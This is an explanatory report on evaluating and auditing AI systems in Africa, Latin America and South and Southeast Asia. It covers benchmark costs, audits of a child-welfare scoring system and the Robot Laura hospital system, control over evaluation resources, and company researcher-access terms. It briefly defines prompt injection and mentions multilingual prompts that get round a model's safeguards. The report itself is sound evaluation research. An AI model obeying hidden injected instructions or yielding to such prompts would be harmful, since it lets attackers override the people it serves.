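The Frontier Model Forum proposes AI safety institutes as secure hosts for the most sensitive tests. Singapore's institute could clearly do this in Southeast Asia. Kenya's is the obvious candidate in Africa because it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing there. India's institute could serve South Asia, although neighbouring countries might not want to depend on it. Latin America and the Caribbean have no member of the international network, so a university or regional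 body would probably have to host the tests there.

A government host also has a conflict of interest when a benchmark covers the government's own identity or welfare system. It would be better for a university or civil society group to hold those prompts, and for the safety institute to hold the ones on weapons and cyberattacks.

The host should run the tests itself, because sending the prompts to a developer would reveal them. It can test an open-weight model without the prompts leaving its own machines. Testing a hosted model sends the prompts to the provider, so the host needs an agreement that the provider will not store them or train on them.

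### What a test costs to run

The basic cost of running a benchmark is

models × languages × prompts × repeats × tokens per answer × price per token.

Suppose a team tests five models in ten languages, with 1,000 prompts in each language, and runs each prompt five times. That makes 250,000 answers. If each takes 500 tokens, including the prompt, and a million tokens cost 5 dollars, the bill is 625 dollars, not counting pay for the people who write, translate and check the material. Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so a real budget should separate the two.

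Evaluations cost more in poorly supported languages because developers choose a model's tokens largely from English text. A common English word is often one token, while a word in Amharic or Odia may need several. If five of the ten languages in the example need three times as many tokens as English, the bill doubles to 1,250 dollars. A team can measure this beforehand by running a few translated prompts through each model and comparing the token counts. Adan and colleagues also cite research showing that speakers of low-resource languages pay more for the same useful output, and that exchange rates add to the uncertainty because providers charge in US dollars.

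Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers generally charge for that text too. In Sarkar's follow-up, the amount of reasoning on a single prompt ranged from nothing to more than 18,000 characters. An extra 2,000 tokens per answer would add $2,500 to the cost of the example.

Using a model to judge answers can cost more than generating them. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of 35 medical benchmarks, estimated that generating answers with the small model GPT-4o mini cost about 39 dollars and judging them cost 766 dollars. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated that generating and judging the answers each cost about 768 dollars.

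Project costs vary widely. The main experiment in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) collected 16,564 answers from eight mostly small or cheap models for 5.35 dollars. In *M3Kang* (2026), running hosted models on a mathematics test in 108 languages cost 2,375 dollars. Dias warns that access to hosted models can cost evaluators thousands of dollars, which is true of larger projects but not of every useful test.

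Prices have also fallen fast. HELM's 2022 evaluation of 30 models cost $38,001 for hosted models, plus 19,500 GPU hours for the others. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total at roughly $100,000. The research group Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were the most recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the lowest rate from each source, four years would reduce HELM's $38,001 to about $6 or $61, respectively.

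The estimated savings are for a fixed level of ability, so evaluators who test the newest models will save less. The best models remain expensive, and tests of agents use far more tokens. One project described by Hugging Face spent about $40,000 to run nine agent benchmarks on nine models once, and eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Regional evaluators benefit more when they test the small, cheap models that local organisations can run themselves. These models also tend to have the largest safety gaps between languages.

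A smaller test is another way to save money. AfroBench, which measures models' abilities in 64 African languages, has a smaller version called AfroBench-Lite that uses only some of the languages and tasks. Because the cost formula multiplies languages by tasks, halving both cuts the bill to about a quarter. A team can then run the small version on each new model and the full one occasionally, but between full runs it learns nothing new about the omitted languages.

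Cutting the number of prompts is riskier for safety tests than for tests that only rank models. Hugging Face reports that researchers have reduced the computing for some fixed benchmarks 100- to 200-fold and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the saving was at most about 3.5-fold. But a safety evaluator usually needs to know how often a model does harm in each language, which a ranking does not show. If 5 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe, a test with 100 prompts has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so it could not reliably distinguish that model from one that gives unsafe answers nearly twice as often. When money is short, adding new prompts generally improves the estimate more than repeating old ones.

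## How an AI system already in use is audited

Anyone with the prompts and the model can rerun a benchmark, but an audit of a system in use depends on the records of real patients, children or welfare claimants, and on an organisation's willingness to show them to outsiders. The audit usually has eight steps. Someone commissions it, and the auditors agree its scope, obtain access, check the data and compare results for different groups. They then report their findings, the organisation responds, and someone decides whether to publish.

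The most detailed example from the four regions is a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Each month it produces lists of which children local childhood offices in pilot municipalities should look at first. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 and delivered a report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings without naming the country.

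### Commission and scope

Eticas did that audit for the ministry in charge of social and family policy, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. The funder's involvement gave the auditors broad access to data, but only the institutions that had commissioned the audit could decide whether to publish it.

The makers of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital AI system, volunteered for its audit. They were already partners in the regional AI initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned the audit. Companies that expect bad results are less likely to volunteer, so voluntary audits probably make AI systems in general look better than they are.

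A court in Buenos Aires ordered an examination of the city's facial recognition system after two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against its use. By law, the system could search only for people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the court's technical experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and that a judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. Testing how accurately the software recognised faces would not have revealed these searches, because the fault lay in how people used it.

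The audit therefore has to cover the organisation as well as the software. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing evaluation methods cover both how an organisation builds and runs a system and the results the system produces. Auditors also need a standard to judge the system against. Aránguiz Villagrán, in *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, describes audits as basically a check of compliance with some standard, and warns that they are not enough on their own to limit a system's effects.

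The scope should also state the exact version of the system. The Inter-American Development Bank's audit report, *Robô Laura* (2021), covers version 1.0, from 2017. By the time of the audit, the company was moving from detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to predicting patient deterioration in general. The auditors tested for bias only by sex and age. They also interviewed the developers and clinical staff about how hospitals used the alerts, and reviewed the handling of personal data.

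### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluation. Transluce's announcement of the forum's launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists eight speakers, none from an organisation in the four regions.

According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires at least open-ended query access, which lets evaluators send the system any inputs they choose and see its outputs. Ideally, they can also examine its internals. They need enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, enough time, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how they present the results. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, also lists limits on conflicts of interest, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information as conditions.

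SecureBio's rules are an example of how an evaluator can meet these conditions. It refuses funding that depends on its results, and it says publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

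The forum wrote AEF-1 for outside evaluations of companies' systems, so it needs additions before it is used to audit a system at a hospital or a ministry. The auditors would also need records of what happened to people after the system scored them, rules to protect those people's privacy, and a clear rule on publication. SecureBio lists releasing its own independent reports as a practice it follows in addition to AEF-1, so an evaluator should not assume that the standard guarantees a separate public report.

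Developers and evaluators can settle most of the terms of an audit in advance through a written agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns developers of the most advanced models, recommends that the agreement cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection. Evaluators often cannot foresee everything they will need, so the agreement should also include a way for them to request more. If the developer controls the evaluators' notes or records too tightly, the assessment loses credibility.

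### What auditors can learn with different kinds of access

Auditors without access to a system's internals can still learn a lot, as the cases that Galdon Clavell and Magaard collected demonstrate.

| What auditors can obtain | What they can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Stated purpose and rules | Sisbén IV, Colombia's social classification system |
| A published method | Flaws that appear when they rebuild the system | Teenage pregnancy prediction in Salta |
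| The ability to submit inputs | Error rates for different groups, but rarely the causes | Commercial face and speech recognition in India |
| Records of decisions and outcomes | Which groups the system fails in practice | Robot Laura; wage payments in India |
| Training data and development records | Why errors arise and who is missing from the data | The child-welfare system |

A University of Buenos Aires laboratory rebuilt the pregnancy-prediction system used in Salta and found contamination in the training data and bias in the database. The laboratory did not need the province's cooperation because it worked from the published method.

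Three academic teams in India tested commercial services by submitting Indian faces and voices and measuring the errors. All three adapted the method of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 American study of face-analysis software. Services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian users. One of the teams also found that poor labels in the test data could distort an audit's results.

Another Indian group, LibTech India, studied outcomes instead. It analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the national rural employment guarantee, which relied on the Aadhaar digital identity system, and broke down delays and rejections by caste. These findings are probably more useful to people waiting for their wages than knowing how the software works.

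Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude from such work that the AI "black box" is largely a myth and that auditors mostly need to study outcomes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) instead calls for controlled access to a model's internals and to the history of its training data, because outside testing can miss hidden weaknesses.

The child-welfare audit gives some support to both. Auditors could compare the system's scores with later events to measure how many children it missed. But they needed development records to discover that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from both training and testing, even though the system scores these children every month. For a prediction system like this, training data and development records are probably the most useful internal material. Access to weights matters more when auditors are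 looking for hidden behaviour in a large language model.

Auditors sometimes get almost no access to the system they want to audit. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records thought to belong to the same person. It could not get access, so it published its planned method and its findings on human rights instead. Those findings can document harm to people who lose benefits, but nobody can use them to calculate how often the system links the wrong records. Amnesty has far more money and legal support than most local groups, which suggests that extra resources alone would not have secured access.

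### Checking the target and the data

Before measuring accuracy, auditors need to check what the system predicts. Staff using the child-welfare system were told that its score showed a child's vulnerability, but it estimated how likely the child was to enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Eticas tested five possible measures and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best.

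Many children suffer severe abuse or neglect without entering such a programme. The programme may have no places, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the child. The model therefore identifies children who resemble those the agency has already dealt with, and it can miss children whom the state has always overlooked. A team could detect this from the design documents before running any statistics.

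The auditors also examined the model's 280 variables, which came from seven official sources, including the census, education records and criminal records. Some variables described situations that were rare in the data but had a large effect on the score. For example, only 0.3 per cent of records mentioned a mother's substance abuse, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The auditors recommended removing such variables from the model and handling those cases under explicit rules.

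The choice of records can weaken an audit. The developer of Robot Laura supplied the 2,874 records used to audit the system, all from one hospital in southern Brazil, although about 40 hospitals and clinics used it. According to the Inter-American Development Bank report, the company trains a separate model for any hospital with five years of its own data and uses a general model elsewhere. In both cases, the local medical team chooses the score at which the system raises an alert. Error rates at one hospital are therefore a poor guide to those at another. The audit would be stronger if the auditors chose several hospitals at random and got the records directly from them.

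### What an accuracy figure can hide

The main result reported for the child-welfare system was an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94. The AUC is the chance that, given one randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family and one who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Staff get a list of children, and the system suggests an alert for those with scores in the top 5 per cent. At this threshold, it detected 73 per cent of the children who were separated.

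Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not calculate what share of the flagged children were true cases, but their figures allow an estimate. About 3 in every 1,000 children are separated from their families. For 100,000 children, that gives the following numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later separated | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

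Only 219 of the 5,000 flagged children are true cases, or about 4 per cent. The same result comes from a short formula:

share of alerts that are true = detection rate × event rate / share flagged = 0.73 × 0.003 / 0.05 = 0.044

This estimate assumes that the system flags exactly 5 per cent of the children it scores and that the 73 per cent applies at that cut-off. It also assumes that separations are as common among all the children it scores as in the data the auditors used. If separations were twice as common in the pilot municipalities, almost 9 per cent of the flagged children would be true cases.

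A "true case" here is a child whom the state later separated from their family. Some of the other 4,781 flagged children may also have been in danger, so the calculation does not show how many alerts were useless.

The AUC does not depend on how common an event is, so a model with an AUC of 0.94 can produce mostly true alerts for a common event and mostly false ones for a rare event. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation inflates the AUC, but rarity by itself does not raise it.

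Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. A flagged child is almost 15 times as likely as the average child to be a true case, so the list could be a reasonable way to decide which families to offer help first. It would be a very poor reason to remove a child or treat the parents as suspects.

The 81 missed children are a separate danger because a caseworker who thinks the system is "94 per cent accurate" may wrongly assume that a child who isn't on the list is safe. The auditors recommended telling staff the detection rate instead of the AUC. Staff also need to know the share of alerts that are correct, because a system can raise its detection rate simply by flagging more children.

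### Comparing groups

An overall result can also hide large differences between groups. In the child-welfare and Robot Laura audits, Eticas used Aequitas, a software toolkit that calculates the ratio of one group's rate to another's. In the Robot Laura audit, Eticas treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable.

The child-welfare model rated children who are citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so they are likely to be missing from the records the model uses. The difference therefore probably does not mean that foreign children are safer.

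The model also gave indigenous children higher scores than other children, although the developers had excluded indigenous status from its variables. A model can often infer a person's group from other information, such as where they live or how much they earn. Excluding the variable mainly made the difference harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, so that the model could not use it.

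The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Children with information about their mother on file were about twice as likely to get a high-risk prediction, while those with information about their father were less likely to. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get one. Scores also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, which supported Eticas's earlier concern that the system would work as a poverty detector.

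The real risk may differ between groups, so these ratios do not prove that the predictions were wrong. Auditors can test the predictions by comparing detection rates and false-alarm rates between groups. The auditors recommended this kind of analysis for the child-welfare system, and the Laura audit had the data for it.

Laura predicted that 31.2 per cent of men would die in hospital, and 17.4 per cent did. For women, the figures were 26.2 and 12.3 per cent. The designers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer deaths, and 5 to 6 per cent of results were false negatives. Even if the system had caught every death, only 56 per cent of its alerts for men and 47 per cent for women would have been correct. Some apparent false alarms may have saved patients, however, because staff acted on the alerts.

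Differences were larger among younger adults. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9 per cent of alerts were correct for men and 39.3 per cent for women. The system also missed deaths among women of that age at 1.43 times the comparison rate. Changing the alert threshold for young women would not solve both problems, because a lower threshold would catch more deaths but cause more false alarms. The model would have to better distinguish the young women who die from those who survive.

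Earlier research had not revealed this. In data from six Brazilian hospitals, the best machine-learning model tested had an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.697 for a standard hospital early-warning score. According to the Inter-American Development Bank report, none of the earlier studies had examined differences between social groups. The audit's own group results also need some caution, because splitting 2,874 patients by age and sex leaves small groups, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no margins of error.

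### Findings and the organisation's response

A useful audit finding identifies a fault that somebody can correct. Laura's auditors recommended warning hospital staff that its results were weaker for women aged 18 to 39, adjusting the scores near the alert threshold and testing again. They also recommended giving staff and patients the system's error rates for each group. The report informed the company and a regional policy programme, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not say whether the system improved.

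They also do not know whether the ministry acted on any recommendation for the child-welfare system, which they assume is still in use. Both cases lack a published response stating what the organisation accepted, what it rejected and when the system would be tested again. Auditors could make such a response part of the original agreement.

A system is easier to change while it is still being developed. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ carried out thirteen lighter assessments of AI projects in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Each began with a survey and a call to agree the scope. The assessors then analysed the project, discussed it in depth with the development team and local experts, wrote a report on the risks and possible remedies, and followed up later.

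*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the method, states that a responsible AI assessment is not a formal audit and cannot replace one. The assessors tested the method in 2023 on seven projects, most of which were still preparing their data. Two of the thirteen projects in the full set, a collection of texts in Kenyan languages and a citizen-science project in coastal Indonesia, mainly gathered data and did not make decisions about people.

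Early assessment made corrections easier. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing women and men better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publication. For landslide warnings in Rwanda, they proposed adding data on population and construction so that the risk maps would reflect changes in where people live.

Projects built on language models had other problems. One assessment covered a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics. But they had no plan for AI-related incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Several organisations supplied the data, model and services, so it was unclear who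 would be responsible if a farmer received harmful advice.

The thirteen assessments show that development teams in these countries will share code, data and models with outsiders when a funder asks. They are weaker evidence of independent scrutiny, because GIZ supported the projects that Eticas used to test the method, and GIZ staff helped write it. Teams gained no certificate, contract or extra funding by fixing the problems. The programme behind the assessments ran from 2019 to 2026, according to GIZ's *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026), so further work would probably need another source of money.

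In Chile, GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, works with public bodies in a similar way. Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* describes how GobLab's ethical algorithms project began in 2020 with public procurement, when a government can still set conditions. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, GobLab has assessed more than a dozen models in public use for bias and transparency since 2021. It publishes case summaries, not full audit reports. Cooperation makes it easier to gain access to an agency, but readers of a summary cannot easily judge whether the assessors missed something or softened a finding.

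### Findings that nobody publishes

The unreleased child-welfare report is the clearest failure of the process. The auditors had good access and found serious faults, yet for six years caseworkers and families elsewhere could learn nothing from the work. In 2020 and 2021, Eticas examined a database of more than 25,000 people in its audit of a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies. That report also remains unpublished.

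Child-protection records are extremely sensitive, and an agency may refuse an audit if it expects public embarrassment. These are legitimate reasons for caution, but they don't justify keeping the overall detection rate secret, since it identifies no child. The parties can also agree on publication before anyone knows the results, for example in the grant that pays for the system.

Audits required by law may still go unpublished. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 per cent of covered employers published one. The published audits reported results within acceptable limits. If organisations can withhold bad results, the published audits will make the field look better than it is.

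Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that an audit creates accountability when it is published. Their comparison of Laura with the child-welfare system is weak evidence for this, because they document no change in either system. Of the cases they describe, Buenos Aires had the clearest consequence, and there a judge had the power to act on the findings. Publication lets others act, but someone still needs the authority to order a correction.

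### How many audits have been published

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in the four regions over the past ten years. Their count includes second-party and third-party work that examines a particular system's training data, behaviour or effects and produces documented findings, but not journalism, advocacy or reviews of a country's readiness for AI. Under the strictest definition, they put the total at roughly ten to fifteen.

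Both numbers are hard to reproduce from the paper. GobLab's cases and the thirteen GIZ assessments add up to more than 25, so the higher count must leave some of them out. The paper describes only about six published audits that clearly fit the definition: Laura, Salta, Buenos Aires and the three Indian studies of commercial services. The paper does not describe its search method, so the search may have missed reports in local languages or in government archives.

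Eticas also has an interest in the result. It sells audits, and its own work makes up a large part of the record it counted. Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper mainly recommends that funders require independent evaluations, which would create more business for firms like Eticas. The paper discloses these roles, and its conclusion that audits are rare would hold even if the count were considerably off. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and the paper reports finding no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

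### What others can check when the data are confidential

No outside team can reproduce the child-welfare audit, because the report, the records and the name of the country are confidential. Readers can check only whether the published numbers are consistent with each other. The Laura report gives far more results, including breakdowns by sex, age and both combined, but outsiders cannot recalculate them without the patients' records.

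Another team could replicate the Laura audit at a different hospital if it had each patient's sex, age, ward, model score, prediction and outcome, along with the alert threshold. Similar results would suggest that the problem is in the model, while different results might be due to the local threshold or patients. In Salta, outsiders could rebuild the system itself because its method was public.

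Auditors can publish a good deal without releasing anyone's records. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Auditors of a deployed system should also disclose who paid for the audit, who chose the sample, what they could not see and how the organisation responded.

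The most useful addition would be a table of four counts for every group: true alerts, false alarms, missed cases and people correctly left unflagged. Readers could then calculate the detection rate, the share of alerts that are true and the ratios between groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper gives no such table for the child-welfare system, so the 4 per cent above is only an estimate.

If a table shows that only two children in a village were separated from their families, neighbours could probably identify them. To protect people in small groups, auditors can combine small places or age groups and withhold any count below a fixed minimum. They should list what they combined, because otherwise an organisation could hide a bad result inside a larger group.

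Publishing the analysis code would let others find mistakes in the calculations. The auditors could supply invented records in the same format as the real ones so that others can run the code, with a clear warning that the results from those records mean nothing. If the code contains confidential details of the model, they can publish only the part that compares predictions with outcomes.

The organisation should also keep a locked copy of the audited records and the model version. A second team could then rerun the code on the organisation's computers, under the same confidentiality rules, and publish only whether the totals matched. This would catch errors in the analysis, but not a biased choice of records. The second team would have to draw its own new sample to check for that bias.

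## Who controls the models, computing and data that evaluators need

Outsiders who want to audit a ministry's AI system need the ministry's permission to see its records. Evaluators of a hosted model likewise depend on the company that runs it, and many also need someone else's money or computers. Adan and colleagues argue that these suppliers influence what evaluators can test, publish and repeat, and call this a control gap.

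### A framework for describing control

The PAAI framework has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and design authority has two levels. Evaluators with framework authority set the rules, including what counts as harm, which judge model to use and how to analyse the results. Those with only content authority contribute tasks, data or languages to a test whose rules someone else has set.

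Access covers the terms on which evaluators get resources, such as who may apply, how long the support lasts and whether evaluators run the models themselves. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous and suits the places where people use the model. Independence includes being able to choose which models to test, attack them without risking access, repeat tests and publish freely.

The two kinds of authority combine into four configurations.

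| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya in the joint testing exercises |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluators | Others, or the project uses none | IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluators | The evaluators, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
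| Execution without design | Others | The evaluators | The EU AI Office in the agentic exercise |

Each configuration needs a different remedy. A team in constrained independence mainly needs more money, but money alone would do little for a team in extractive collaboration, which would still have no say in what the test measures.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

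African evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The table shows six of the projects.

| Project | What it tested | Main support | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five southern African languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
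| InkubaLM | A small language model on six tasks | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 African languages | Free Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 African languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six African languages | Free OpenAI credits | Partial |

Sunbird paid for its computing with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy that had no say in the design. Sunbird could publish freely, but further work depends on another grant. SAfriSenti had no outside funding. Its South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets but relied on volunteers to label them, which limits how far the project can grow.

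IrokoBench's organisers had to apply separately to the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and to programmes run by Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere. All five sources were temporary. Uhura tested models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, which had provided credits and employed several co-authors. The team could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended the team's access.

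Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is partly true by definition. They define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without authority over infrastructure could hardly have received a high rating.

They also classify projects inconsistently. Their rule treats free credits from a company as partial infrastructure authority, and they apply it to InkubaLM. But they classify the infrastructure of AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura as external, although all three used such credits. If they had applied the rule to every project, none that ran models would have had design authority alone. The evidence would then support only the narrower claim that projects relying on company credits had partial independence.

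The two highly independent projects also had an easier task, because they worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves. Neither tested the safety of a company's hosted model. Such a test could hardly get a high rating under these rules, because the provider can close the account even if a foundation pays for it.

Other cases suggest that control is only part of the problem. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans from 120 pregnant patients for a study led from Barcelona. Researchers in Spain did all the model training and analysis on one standard graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware was not the obstacle. Adan and colleagues think the African hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Training staff would address some of these gaps.

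Criticising a benchmark takes even less infrastructure. Qhala, a Kenyan organisation, used public documents to criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases. It also proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines, but building and running that test would take resources that Qhala is not known to have.

None of the five capability projects documents access to the internals of a company's model or to any model before its release. Their results therefore came too late to affect the decision to release.

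### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues also compiled 29 records of what members of the international network did in its three joint testing exercises, with one record for each institute in each exercise. Seven contain almost no information because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the American, British and Singaporean institutes, which led it. The table shows the two later exercises.

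| Institute | Multilingual and hacking exercise | Agentic exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led and ran the main language tests | Led and ran the fraud and leak tests |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran the hacking tests | Led and ran the hacking tests |
| Japan | Co-led and ran its own tests | Translated and annotated; no recorded runs |
| Australia | Ran its own tests | Ran hacking tests |
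| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; no recorded runs | Added tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Translated and annotated; no recorded runs | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | Commented; no recorded runs | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Translated and annotated; no recorded runs | Translated and annotated; no recorded runs |
| Kenya | Annotated; no recorded runs | Wrote tasks, translated and annotated; no recorded runs |
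| United States | Commented; no recorded runs | Did not take part |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya had a larger role in the second exercise than in the first. It wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks that Seah and colleagues list, along with the simulated tools that agents needed for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and wrote the scoring guides. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed to the design without leading, and all three ran models.

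This division was a practical problem because the judge models' verdicts differed most from people's in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes that controlled the judges were not the ones that knew these languages best. Kenya could report the errors in Kiswahili but had no documented power to change the judge. No Indian institute took part, although the exercise covered two major Indian languages.

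A country's wealth alone does not explain who ran the models. Canada is rich, yet its documented role was much like Kenya's. Japan ran its own tests in one exercise and apparently none in the next, so an institute that can run models may still take a different role.

The division may also have been sensible specialisation. If one institute runs all the main tests with the same settings, the results are easier to compare. In the pilot, different settings had changed one model's mathematics score by more than six points. But the institutes discovered this only because more than one of them had run the test.

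The evidence comes only from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members. Kenya may have run models that these documents don't mention, and they don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run any. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about this. For now, the records show that Kenya's role was limited, but not that anyone prevented it from doing more.

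### How much computing evaluators need

Computing is scarce in underrepresented regions. According to research cited by Dias, the United States has 75 per cent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and China has 15 per cent. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI.

An essay from the Washington think tank Brookings reports a survey of African data scientists who use the contest platform Zindi. Only 1 per cent had GPUs on site, and another 4 per cent paid for them through a cloud service. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. This may be the source of a widely quoted United Nations figure that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing they need. However, Zindi users are a poor guide to what a university or safety institute has. Power cuts are a further problem. Sub-Saharan African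 countries have an average of 87 a year, compared with one in North America.

Many evaluations need far less computing than training a model does. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on high-end GPUs. According to the Brookings essay, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, an older high-end GPU. At that rate, Sunbird's 20 hours would have cost about $330.

A team in Dakar or Lima can test a hosted model from a laptop if it has money and a steady connection. A shortage of computing therefore explains little of why so few teams do this. The main constraints are permission and money. Local GPUs matter more to teams that examine a model's internals, handle records that cannot leave the country, or run large open-weight models, which need several expensive GPUs.

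### What companies offer researchers

Several AI companies give researchers free credits to use their models. The table compares the 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* with those in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, or more in rare cases |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month |
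| Subjects | Responsible use, risks and social effects | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard public ones |
| Location | Countries where OpenAI offers its programming interface | Countries where Claude is available |
| Tests with harmful prompts | Usage policies still apply | Usage policy still applies |

OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and the company does not extend or renew them, although researchers can apply again. Researchers who move to another university also have to reapply, because they cannot take their credits with them. Anthropic can reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. It says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

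At $5 per million tokens, a $1,000 grant pays for 400,000 answers on simple benchmarks, at 500 tokens each including the prompt. Testing agents costs much more. The project that ran nine agent benchmarks on nine models spent about $40,000, an average of almost $500 to run one benchmark on one model. At that rate, the grant would cover about two runs.

A bigger problem is that a team cannot count on getting credits again, so it can't promise to test each new model or repeat its evaluation every year. Anthropic offers access to some retired models in special cases, at the normal price, which could help a team repeat an old test.

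The other companies' terms were similar when Adan and colleagues checked them in December 2025. Support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Cohere ended when a project or funding cycle finished or a fixed amount of credit ran out, and none renewed automatically. The researchers found no published access programme from Cassava Technologies, an African technology company. The Lacuna Fund's grants are also temporary, but they require open data and public results. Google's philanthropic arm is one of the fund's backers, so the fund is not entirely separate from the industry.

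OpenAI's programme page refers applicants to its *Sharing & publication policy*, so Adan and colleagues go too far when they also report that none of the commercial programmes publishes rules on what researchers may publish. In the policy, OpenAI welcomes research publications and asks researchers to report safety problems immediately. It also says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" in response to publications about security or misuse, but doesn't explain what these might be. An evaluator who uses Yoruba prompts to get round a model's safeguards therefore cannot know in advance how the company will respond.

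Researchers with early access have even less assurance that it will continue. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms*, which cover access for safety research, allow the company to withdraw any feature without notice.

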